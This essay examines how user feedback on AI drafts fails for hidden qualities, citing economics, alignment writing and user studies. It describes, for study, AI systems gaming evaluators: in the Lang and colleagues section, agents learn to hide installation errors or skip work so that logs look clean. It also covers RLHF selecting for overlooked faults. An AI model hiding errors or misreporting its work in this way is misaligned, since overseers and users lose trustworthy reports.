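# What feedback on drafts can and cannot correct when the user lacks the expertise to judge them

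## Specifying a task by reacting to drafts

People who use an AI system for writing, programming or planning rarely begin with a complete description of what they want. They make a request in a sentence or two, say what is wrong with the result, and accept a version after a few rounds. They supply most of the detail through these reactions. This works well for things the user can judge by looking, such as the tone of a letter or the colours of a poster, but much less well for things they care about and cannot judge, such as whether a program is secure, an argument is sound or a plan is likely to succeed. It is still an open question how much people can specify this way on tasks beyond their expertise, and the question is increasingly practical.

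### The steps of the loop

Suppose a physiotherapist who runs a small practice and cannot program asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to build a website where patients can book appointments. This is her request, and the working site the agent produces is the draft. She clicks through it and types her critique: the buttons are too small, the calendar should start on a Monday, the confirmation email sounds cold. Critique can be anything from "make it shorter" to a named error. The agent revises the site and she inspects it again, until she decides that it is good enough and puts it online. That decision is her approval, and the whole cycle is the draft-and-critique loop. Programmers use the term "vibe coding" for building software this way, with little or no reading of the code.

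Reacting to drafts is common. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* studied 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in January 2026, and 85.7% of them included some iteration and refinement, according to PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*. The sample included only conversations with more than one turn, so the share among all uses must be lower. Users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations, and around 41% contained an example of good output, according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) also advises readers to treat the first response as a draft and push back on it.

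Approval also matters beyond the single job, because developers use human judgements of outputs to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that are rated highly by people or by a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human ratings. A high rating, like a user's approval of a draft, depends on what the rater was able to judge.

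Users of a generative model describe the outcome they want and leave the operations to the machine, whereas users of older software such as a word processor pick an operation, say deleting a word, and see its effect. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) starts from this change and divides the work of getting the right result into three parts. Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce, process alignment concerns how it should produce it, and evaluation alignment is the help a user gets in checking and understanding the output. The paper's example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. For specification alignment, the system can restate the job before starting (an app in JavaScript and HTML, where users can add and delete items) so that the user can correct it. For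 process alignment, it can name the code libraries it will use. For evaluation alignment, it can provide comments in the code or a trial run in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment).

The physiotherapist goes through little of this. She has no opinion on libraries, and the site itself is the first restatement of her request that she sees. Terry and colleagues allow for agreement on the specification after the fact, which they note can be efficient when fixing the result is no harder than fixing the request. But she then has to use the draft both to find out what she wants and to check whether she has got it, and she can do very well at the first and badly at the second.

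Terry and colleagues acknowledge that checking an AI's output can be hard. A user can usually tell at a glance whether a generated image meets her needs, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. Twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to stack spheres, and concluded that they could not certify it. These are extreme cases, and a specialist often finds a particular flaw in a program quickly. For users who know little about code, Terry and colleagues suggest comments, a plain-language explanation, a diagram of the program's structure, or a sandbox run that shows the result. The first three would give the physiotherapist the agent's own account of its work, while the sandbox run would give her independent evidence, but only about what she thought to try.

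### Learning what one wants from a draft

People don't write better requests at the start partly because they often don't yet know exactly what they want. Research on crowdsourcing, where a requester splits a job among many online workers, found this well before chatbots. Citing that research, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that requesters often start with an ill-defined sense of their needs and rewrite their instructions after seeing the workers' wrong attempts. An earlier team of researchers called this "understanding through failure".

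Petridis and colleagues studied tasks where failures come too slowly to learn from. They asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two versions of a specification for a large project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system that would work alone for a long stretch. For the colleague, the participants wrote down the aim and left room to explore. For the AI, they wrote rigid and exhaustive instructions because they doubted that the system would infer what they had left out. The usual cycle of prompt, output and adjusted prompt stops working when a result takes hours to arrive, so the writer has to foresee every ambiguity before seeing any output. The paper suggests, among other remedies, that the system produce rough versions early to help users discover what the outcome should be. The participants did not run their specifications, so the study is evidence about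 what experienced users expect to need.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that people form their standards while judging. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's output. The developer picks criteria and grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades. Nine practitioners with experience building systems that use language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They worked with the output of a model that had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

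Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but could work out their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also changed what their existing criteria meant. Two participants, for example, began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun and failed any output that broke this rule, but after more examples they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants also differed over hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another accepted Nike without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who had been rethinking the same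 rule.

Two participants graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found it useful. One of them discovered rules that the original prompt did not contain. A third participant, who had gone straight to the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The draft-and-critique loop works well in cases like this because even a more careful opening request could not have included rules that the user had not yet recognized.

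The study is small, covers only developers, and uses one main task and a model (GPT-3.5-Turbo) that is now several generations old. The model's age probably matters little, because it was the participants' criteria that drifted. The proper-noun result is harder to interpret. The two participants may have discovered that they had never cared about the occasional exception, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is compatible with both readings, and they doubt that criteria would ever fully settle, even with more time. A user who learns her standards from drafts may also be learning to accept the drafts' usual faults.

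### Two kinds of ignorance

In all the cases described so far, the user lacked knowledge of their own preferences. The physiotherapist does not know whether she wants patients to see a week or a month of free slots until she has seen both, but after that nobody can answer the question better than she can.

She may also be ignorant of a fact about the draft. Suppose each patient's record has its own web address, ending in a number. The site should check that anyone who requests an address is allowed to see that record. If the agent left out the check, a patient who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar will read someone else's notes, and so will a stranger who guesses the pattern. The user wants the records to be private and would have said so if asked, but she doesn't know that they aren't. She may not find out by looking at the site, because the pages look the same to her with or without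 the check.

The EvalGen study includes a harmless instance of the same problem. Five of the nine participants distrusted some of their own grades because they could not assess certain criteria as well as an automatic check could. The clearest example was word count. A person can have a firm view on how long a paragraph should be, read it carefully, and still not know whether it has 90 words or 110. They would have to count the words, because rereading helps very little.

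A hidden quality, such as the missing check, is one that matters to the user but that she cannot judge by inspecting the draft. Anyone can see a surface feature at once, such as length, fluency, a confident tone, a tidy layout or the fact that a program runs. More rounds of critique do not by themselves make a hidden quality visible, because a user can only object to what she has noticed.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

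Economists have studied this problem in consumer markets. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, like the style of a dress, and experience qualities, which the buyer learns only afterwards, like the taste of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. Their typical example was repair work. An owner whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient, but cannot tell whether the car needed the new part on the bill. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute the problem to the customer's lack of expertise to assess the service, combined with the same seller both diagnosing the fault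 and fixing it.

Later writers used "credence" in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) separate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In one, customers do not know what they need, but they can see how well what they get serves them. In the other, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna labelled dolphin-friendly. Dulleck and colleagues list software provision among their prime examples of a credence good. The physiotherapist has both problems. She does not know that a booking site needs to check every request for a record, and she cannot see whether hers does.

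Tuna, which both papers mention, is a useful example. A buyer can read the price before paying and judge the taste at dinner, but may never learn how the fish was caught. Nelson distinguished between qualities of a brand, though he also called whole products search goods or experience goods. The booking site, like the tuna, has more than one kind of quality. Its layout is a search quality, because the physiotherapist sees it at once and can critique it as well as anyone.

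Double bookings are an experience quality. They can happen when two patients open the same free slot within a few seconds of each other and the site saves both appointments. She will not see this while testing alone in one browser, so she discovers it some weeks after approving the site, when two patients arrive for the same ten o'clock appointment.

The open records are a credence quality. Her daily use of the site doesn't reveal them, and anyone who reads the notes without permission has no reason to tell her. She may run the site for years believing it is fine.

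The example is ordinary. RedAccess, an Israeli security start-up, counted about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with popular AI coding tools and found sensitive corporate information in about 5,000 of them, according to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026). Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that one exposed hospital app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. The totals are RedAccess's own, though Axios checked some of the apps itself. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* carried a remark by RedAccess's chief executive that his mother builds apps with one of these tools and probably does not think about "role-based access", the rules on which users may see which data.

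Anthropic found that Claude users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as users who did not, though careful people may simply do more of both. But users do not seem to look harder at output they will rely on. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced code, documents or interactive tools, users gave more precise instructions and then checked less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to flag missing context, 3.7 points less likely to verify facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. These differences are modest, and a transcript does not show what a user tested outside the chat. Even so, running the program would tell the physiotherapist more about the buttons than about the records.

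The comparison with garages has limits. The mechanic in the economists' models knows what the car needs and may profit from lying about it, and much of that literature concerns institutions, such as warranties, that keep him honest. A coding agent that omits an access check need not be cheating anyone. But its user, like the garage's customer, may have trouble judging the work, and how much trouble depends on what the user knows. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. It cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in more than knowledge, but this is the pattern one would expect if knowledge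 protects patients from unnecessary treatment.

In the same way, the open records would be a search quality for a web developer, who would think to change the number in the address and see what came back. The physiotherapist could do that herself in a few seconds, but she would have to know that it was worth trying.

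## Why more rounds of feedback cannot fix what the user cannot see

Suppose two coding agents build the physiotherapist's booking site from the same request. One adds the check on who may open a patient's record and the other leaves it out, but the two sites look and behave identically on her screen. She asks both agents for bigger buttons, and because the sites still look identical after the change, she then asks both for a warmer confirmation email. After twenty such rounds, she has sent both agents the same messages and has no reason to approve one site and reject the other.

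### The argument and what breaks it

Let O(d) be everything the user takes in when she inspects a draft d: the pages she opens, the buttons she tries, and the agent's summary as far as she understands it. Her critique depends on O(d), what she saw in earlier rounds, and what she already knew. If O(d) = O(d′) for two drafts d and d′, she gives them the same critique. If the revisions also look the same to her, she gives those the same critique too, and so on for any number of rounds. If she is inconsistent, her critique is partly random, but any given critique is as likely for d as for d′.

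O(d) can leave out things that are in plain view. The physiotherapist may have all of the site's source code in a folder on her desktop, but she cannot read code. Two versions that differ only in their code therefore give her the same O(d), though a web developer would see the difference.

Qualities the user cannot see can still improve over rounds of feedback. The agent may add a missing security check unasked, or the user may type "make sure it's secure", which may well prompt the agent to add it. But she would be just as likely to send that message if the agent had already included the check, and the site looks the same to her afterwards whether or not the message had any effect. Her feedback can make improvement more likely, but it cannot depend on whether the flaw is there.

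The argument fails once she can tell the two drafts apart. She might ask a friend who writes software to look at both sites, run a security test, or have a second AI system review the code. If the results differ between the sites, her critique can differ too. The agent could also tell her "I have not restricted access to patient records", which would help if she understood why this mattered. Using the product can also reveal a difference, as it does with double bookings, but only after she has approved the site.

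She could also learn where to look. If an article prompts her to change the record number in the address, she will see which site has the check. O(d) then changes, even though neither site has. Twenty rounds of commenting on buttons will mostly improve her judgment of buttons, so she will learn to test the address from the loop only if something in it draws her attention to the address bar.

### What inspection, approval and choice are worth

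Two drafts rarely look exactly alike, and a hidden flaw may leave a slight sign that a user occasionally notices. The argument then depends on probabilities, and three short calculations with invented numbers show how much such a sign helps.

Suppose a user notices a flaw with probability p each time she inspects the draft, and the inspections are independent. The probability that she misses it in all k inspections is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a visible flaw with p = 0.8, such as a calendar that starts on the wrong day, the probability that she misses it five times is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. For a hidden flaw with p = 0.05, it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. She would need 14 inspections to have a better than even chance of catching the hidden flaw, and 157 to be as unlikely to miss it as she is to miss the visible flaw in five.

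Treating inspections as independent overstates the benefit of repeating them, because someone who misses a flaw she has never heard of will probably miss it again. Suppose instead that one user in twenty knows about record numbers and always tries changing them, while the other nineteen never do. The average detection rate for a single inspection is still 0.05, but 95% of users now miss the flaw, whether they inspect the draft five times or fifty. Repeated inspection mainly helps users who know what to look for but overlooked it.

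Suppose that 70 out of 100 drafts are right, and that the user approves 90% of the right drafts and 60% of the wrong ones. She then approves 63 right drafts and 18 wrong ones, so her approval raises the chance that a draft is right from 70% to 78% (63 out of 81).

The problem is that she approves 60% of wrong drafts. If she approved only 10% of them, an approved draft would be right 95% of the time. If she approved 90% of them, the same share as for right drafts, an approved draft would be right 70% of the time, no more often than any other draft. A user who reliably recognises good work can therefore still give approvals that mean little. Researchers have measured real false approval rates in experiments. Her rejections are more informative in this example. Of the 19 drafts she turns down, 12 are wrong, which is 63%, against 30% of all drafts.

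Users can also ask for several drafts and keep the one they like best. Suppose each draft has one score for how good it looks and another for a quality the user cannot see. If the two scores are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r, then a draft that scores x on looks has an expected hidden quality of r times x. The best-looking of n drafts therefore has an expected hidden quality of r times the expected maximum of n looks scores. For 16 drafts, that maximum is about 1.77, so the expected hidden quality is about 1.77r.

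If r is 0.3, the chosen draft scores 0.53 on the hidden quality on average, which is better than about 70% of drafts, although it looks better than about 96% of them. If r is −0.2, the expected hidden quality is −0.35, which is worse than about 64% of drafts. In that case, the user would have done better on this quality, on average, by taking the first draft. Generating more drafts increases the expected gain or loss. With 1,000 drafts, the expected maximum score for looks is about 3.24, and the expected hidden quality becomes 0.97 if r is 0.3 and −0.65 if r is −0.2.

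The booking site shows one plausible way a negative correlation could arise. The site has to make patients log in so that it can check who is asking for a record. The physiotherapist will notice the login page and may well dislike it, because it adds a step for patients who only want an appointment. Among the drafts she sees, those without a login page look simpler, and they are the ones that expose the records.

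### Effort moves to what gets measured

Economists have studied the same pattern in employment. In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. The worker's time and attention are limited, so a bonus for the measured task raises effort on that task and draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

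Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to offer weak incentives or even a fixed wage, even when a bonus for the measured part would be easy to pay. This holds even if the worker is honest and the test measures basic skills perfectly. In the draft-and-critique loop, the physiotherapist judges layout well, and the more exacting she is about it, the more the agent has to gain by working on it.

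It is less clear how far the economic argument applies to an AI system. A coding agent does not get tired or resent extra work, but it has a limited budget of time and computation, and some visible improvements directly damage a hidden quality, as when the agent removes the login page. Where neither constraint matters, visible and hidden quality may improve together, and a more capable model may well improve both. The argument is therefore a reason to expect trouble where the two compete, but how often they do remains an open question.

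In a worse case, the worker can interfere with the measurement. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently instead. Customers notice no difference at first, but over time more problems go undetected and the product gets worse. The executive's incentive has reduced the information he needs to improve the product.

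Wentworth argues that RLHF has the same structure, because training selects whatever evaluators rate highly, including outputs with faults that they systematically overlook. For this reason he calls it "uniquely terrible" among approaches to alignment, though he accepts that it will probably fix some problems in the short term. Faults can be concealed without anyone intending it, because when evaluators reward outputs in which they see no problem, training favours both outputs that have no problems and outputs whose problems evaluators can't see.

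### Training on what evaluators can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this worry into a mathematical result. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything that happens while an AI system works. Under that assumption, enough comparisons between pairs of outcomes reveal how much the evaluator values each one, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file. She uses it to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief.

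Training that takes her choices at face value learns the apparent value of each outcome, meaning the value it seems to have given what she saw, and then searches for behaviour with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues split the gap between apparent and real value into two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which she overrates an outcome, and is zero if she does not overrate it. The underestimation error is the amount by which she underrates it. Averaged over everything the AI does, this gives

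apparent value − real value = overestimation − underestimation.

When the behaviour that training selects has a higher apparent value but a lower real value than the behaviour that is really best, the left side of the equation is larger for the selected behaviour. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for more overestimation together with a higher apparent value. Less underestimation together with a lower real value is "overjustification", in which the AI gives up some real value to make its good work easier to see. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if events fully determine what the evaluator observes.

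Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can attempt the installation normally, attempt it while discarding all error messages, or skip it. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, she cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the errors.

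An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. Suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because nobody knows to repair it. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

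| The agent's behaviour | Real average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on her choices rewards hiding errors, although she is better off seeing them. If she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%, an empty log would seem worse to her than a visible error, and the incentive to hide errors would disappear. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their version of the example and trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices. The agents switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

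In Lang and colleagues' example of overjustification, an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can also produce a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If she suspects that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long log. The library gets installed, but she gets pages of output she did not want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting recounting last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

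Greater trust from the evaluator does not solve the NumPy problem. When the simulated evaluator was 90% confident that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation altogether. Skipping leaves the same empty log as a quiet success, with no risk of an error message. The best behaviour was to install the library quietly, but ordinary training did not produce it, whether the evaluator was 90% or only 10% confident.

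Lang and colleagues show that telling the training procedure what the evaluator sees, and what she believes on seeing it, sometimes corrects for her limited view. In the NumPy example, her choices then contain enough information to recover her real values. In the CUDA example they do not, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two cases. As in the indistinguishable-drafts argument, the training procedure cannot determine whether she minds discarding errors a great deal or not at all, even with unlimited comparison data and a perfect model of the user.

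Lang and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected training in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four. Corrected training found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The problems were deliberately tiny and the evaluators were simulated, and the theorem does not show how large the errors will be in practice. As evidence from language models, they cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which training produced deceptive behaviour of this kind.

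The model also assumes an evaluator who would judge correctly if she could see everything. The physiotherapist has a different problem, since she can open the source code files but cannot understand them. The algebra still works if "observation" means what she takes in, but the remedy has to change because showing her more of the code would not help.

Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly would value its behaviour correctly on average without seeing any outcome, though they call this case unrealistic. In a weaker and more familiar version, a user who has read that coding agents often leave out access checks can lower her confidence in every site they build for her, even if she cannot tell which ones lack the checks.

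### Whether judging is easier than producing

People routinely judge things they could not make, which is the main reason to think feedback might work even beyond a user's expertise. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He proposed letting AI systems do most of the research on aligning AI while people concentrate on evaluating it. The plan saves labour only if evaluation is easier than generation, which he argued is true across a wide range of fields.

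His first example is a large class of formal problems for which most computer scientists believe that checking a proposed solution is fundamentally easier than finding one. He also notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and that companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working. The AI researcher Jason Wei similarly writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works properly is quick.

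Leike's most quantitative example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would already agree on about 63%. Committees that agree may also both be wrong, since they can overlook the same hidden error. The figures do support Leike's more limited claim that a short review picks up some real information about a paper.

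Leike himself names several exceptions. Dietary supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, because buyers can't check without laboratory equipment. Code may be harder to check than to write if the reviewer suspects it is malicious and can't safely run it. Evaluation is harder still when someone deliberately hides a flaw. A supplement's contents are a credence quality for its buyers, like the open records on the booking site.

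Wentworth objects that the general principle comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he notes that the formal version concerns a class of problems that computer scientists define as having easily checked solutions, so it is unsurprising that checking is easy there. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. He adds in the comments that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

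One commenter replied that a customer need not accept arbitrary programs. If he asks for a program that stops and receives one whose behaviour he cannot work out, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This works for a customer who can tell that the program is unclear, but nothing about the site strikes the physiotherapist as unclear. The commenter made a stronger point about security flaws, which are hard to find but usually easy for others to confirm once someone has correctly pointed them out. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was shown to them.

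Leike also relies on this asymmetry. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a code base but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real. Critic models are an attempt to exploit this. The difficulty, as another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post noted, is that confirming a particular problem is much easier than confirming that no problems are left. Proving that a site does not leak records means ruling out every way in, while a single example is enough to prove that it does.

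The examples in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* are about questions that nobody asks. In one, a person has an AI system design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works as advertised, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb, although asking the system would have revealed that it could. Repeated testing does not help, because the generator never fails in a test. Wentworth's historical example of slow harm is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and its damage to health became clear only after decades of widespread use.

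Wentworth also disputes that buyers are good judges of ordinary products. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, he describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon and a single hose that blows hot air out of the window. Warm air from outside then enters the house to replace the air that leaves. A buyer feels the cool air but has no other unit to compare it with. The size of the defect is open to argument, and if it is modest, the satisfied reviewers were not far wrong. Official efficiency ratings suggested a loss of 20 to 30%, but Wentworth replied in *Preregistration* that 80% of the weight in those ratings goes to conditions in which it is barely warmer outside than inside.

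Part of the dispute is about whether verifying a solution is easy or only easier than generating one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, which is the stronger claim. The comparison with generating matters to a team that could either write a program or review one, but much less to the physiotherapist. She cannot write a secure booking site, so checking one could be a hundred times easier than writing it and still be beyond her.

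Leike's more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is consistent with this limit. He is more optimistic about alignment overall than he had ever been, but he reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite research on them for a good part of 2025. He also expects many current methods to stop working as they do now once models act in ways that people no longer understand. Many users of coding agents are already in that position. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) goes further, arguing that verification has become the harder problem for coding agents, that every available check is only a proxy for what the user intends, and that training widens the gap between the two.

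Leike's principle holds well for search qualities. The physiotherapist can judge in seconds a layout that would take her months to program. The principle also holds for many hidden flaws once somebody points them out, if she can reproduce them herself. It holds for experience qualities, such as double bookings, only once the site is in use. Wentworth's objections apply to credence qualities, especially to any claim that a draft contains no serious flaw of a kind she has never heard of. If someone tells her to try record 1042 and it opens, she knows that the site is unsafe, but if it doesn't open, she has learned only about that one address.

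## How wrong text wins approval

The calculations above used made-up rates of false approval. Experiments with written answers have measured real rates and shown what readers rely on when they cannot tell whether a text is correct.

### Answering an easier question

Suppose the physiotherapist asks her coding agent to write a privacy notice for the booking site, and one paragraph states how long a practice must keep patients' notes. She should judge whether that period is legally correct, but she doesn't know. She still has to decide what to do with the notice, so she relies on what she can see. The paragraph is clear, names an Act, gives an exact number of years and contains no hedging. It also fits what she half remembers from a training course. It looks right to her, so she types "great, that's accurate".

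Her reply uses the language of truth to report how the paragraph reads, and it leaves no record of what she based it on.

Judging a draft by its clarity and citations is reasonable when a person wrote it, because someone who writes clearly about retention periods and cites the law has usually looked it up. These cues are weaker evidence of correctness with a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph with a plausible reference whether or not the content is right.

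In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed that evaluators often let form and fluency guide their judgement, even when asked to rate different qualities separately. The evaluators assessed anonymised answers from several models over three rounds, first using rating scales with separate criteria and later using checklists. They often conflated correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether an answer rests on evidence), and superficially plausible citations helped to hide errors. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they cannot attribute this growing reliance to task density alone. Their study is more useful for describing how evaluators go wrong than for measuring how often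 they do.

### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the effect of a single surface feature. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and scored about as well as the model did. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

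In one experiment, the researchers varied how confident the model said it was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation were a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by comparing every right answer a participant had seen with every wrong one and counting how often the participant had given the right answer the higher probability. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence that there was no real difference.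 If the result carries over to software, a coding agent that adds three paragraphs on why a site is secure will make the physiotherapist more confident in the site, but no better at judging it.

The model's stated confidence also had a strong effect, which would be reasonable if the wording tracked how likely the model was to be right. In the explanations that models wrote by default, the wording tracked this poorly. Participants who read them scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements of the answers improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice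 questions did not, presumably because readers who know that an answer is doubtful still don't know which one is right.

The researchers chose questions of mixed difficulty, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Participants had some reason to expect more of a chatbot, so part of their overconfidence may come from an unusually hard set of questions. This doesn't affect the scores for telling right answers from wrong ones, which don't depend on how many answers are right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But the study gives no reason to think readers will spot the remaining mistakes more easily.

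### Readers who can check

The participants in that experiment had only the text in front of them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied readers with much better means of checking. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared the replies with accepted human answers and with documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies.

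They then recruited 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students, and showed them pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from a human programmer. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes in total and covered about five questions on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

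In one study, 12 participants overlooked the errors in wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. Seven said they missed errors because the answers seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between how well participants knew a topic and whether they missed errors. With so few participants, that test could easily have missed a real link.

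Most of the errors did not show on the surface. When the code in an answer was wrong, the fault was faulty logic in 48% of cases, a wrong or invented function in 39%, and a syntax error, which stops a program from running at all, in only 2%. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's language was more formal, analytical and confident than that of human programmers, who more often warned of side effects. ChatGPT's answers therefore sounded better but gave readers less information about risk.

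Surface features only partly determined participants' judgments. Participants rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT) and preferred them in 65% of comparisons. They also caught most of the errors. The 39% is a rough estimate from a dozen people, and the 52% describes a model that is now several generations old. If anything, though, the result overstates how well the physiotherapist would do, since these readers knew how to program and could test what they read.

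### Medical and legal advice

Patients and clients are more like the physiotherapist, because they usually cannot test advice before they act on it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers used the combined scores to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then drew 30 answers from each class and 30 written by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

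| Answer | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Understood the answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

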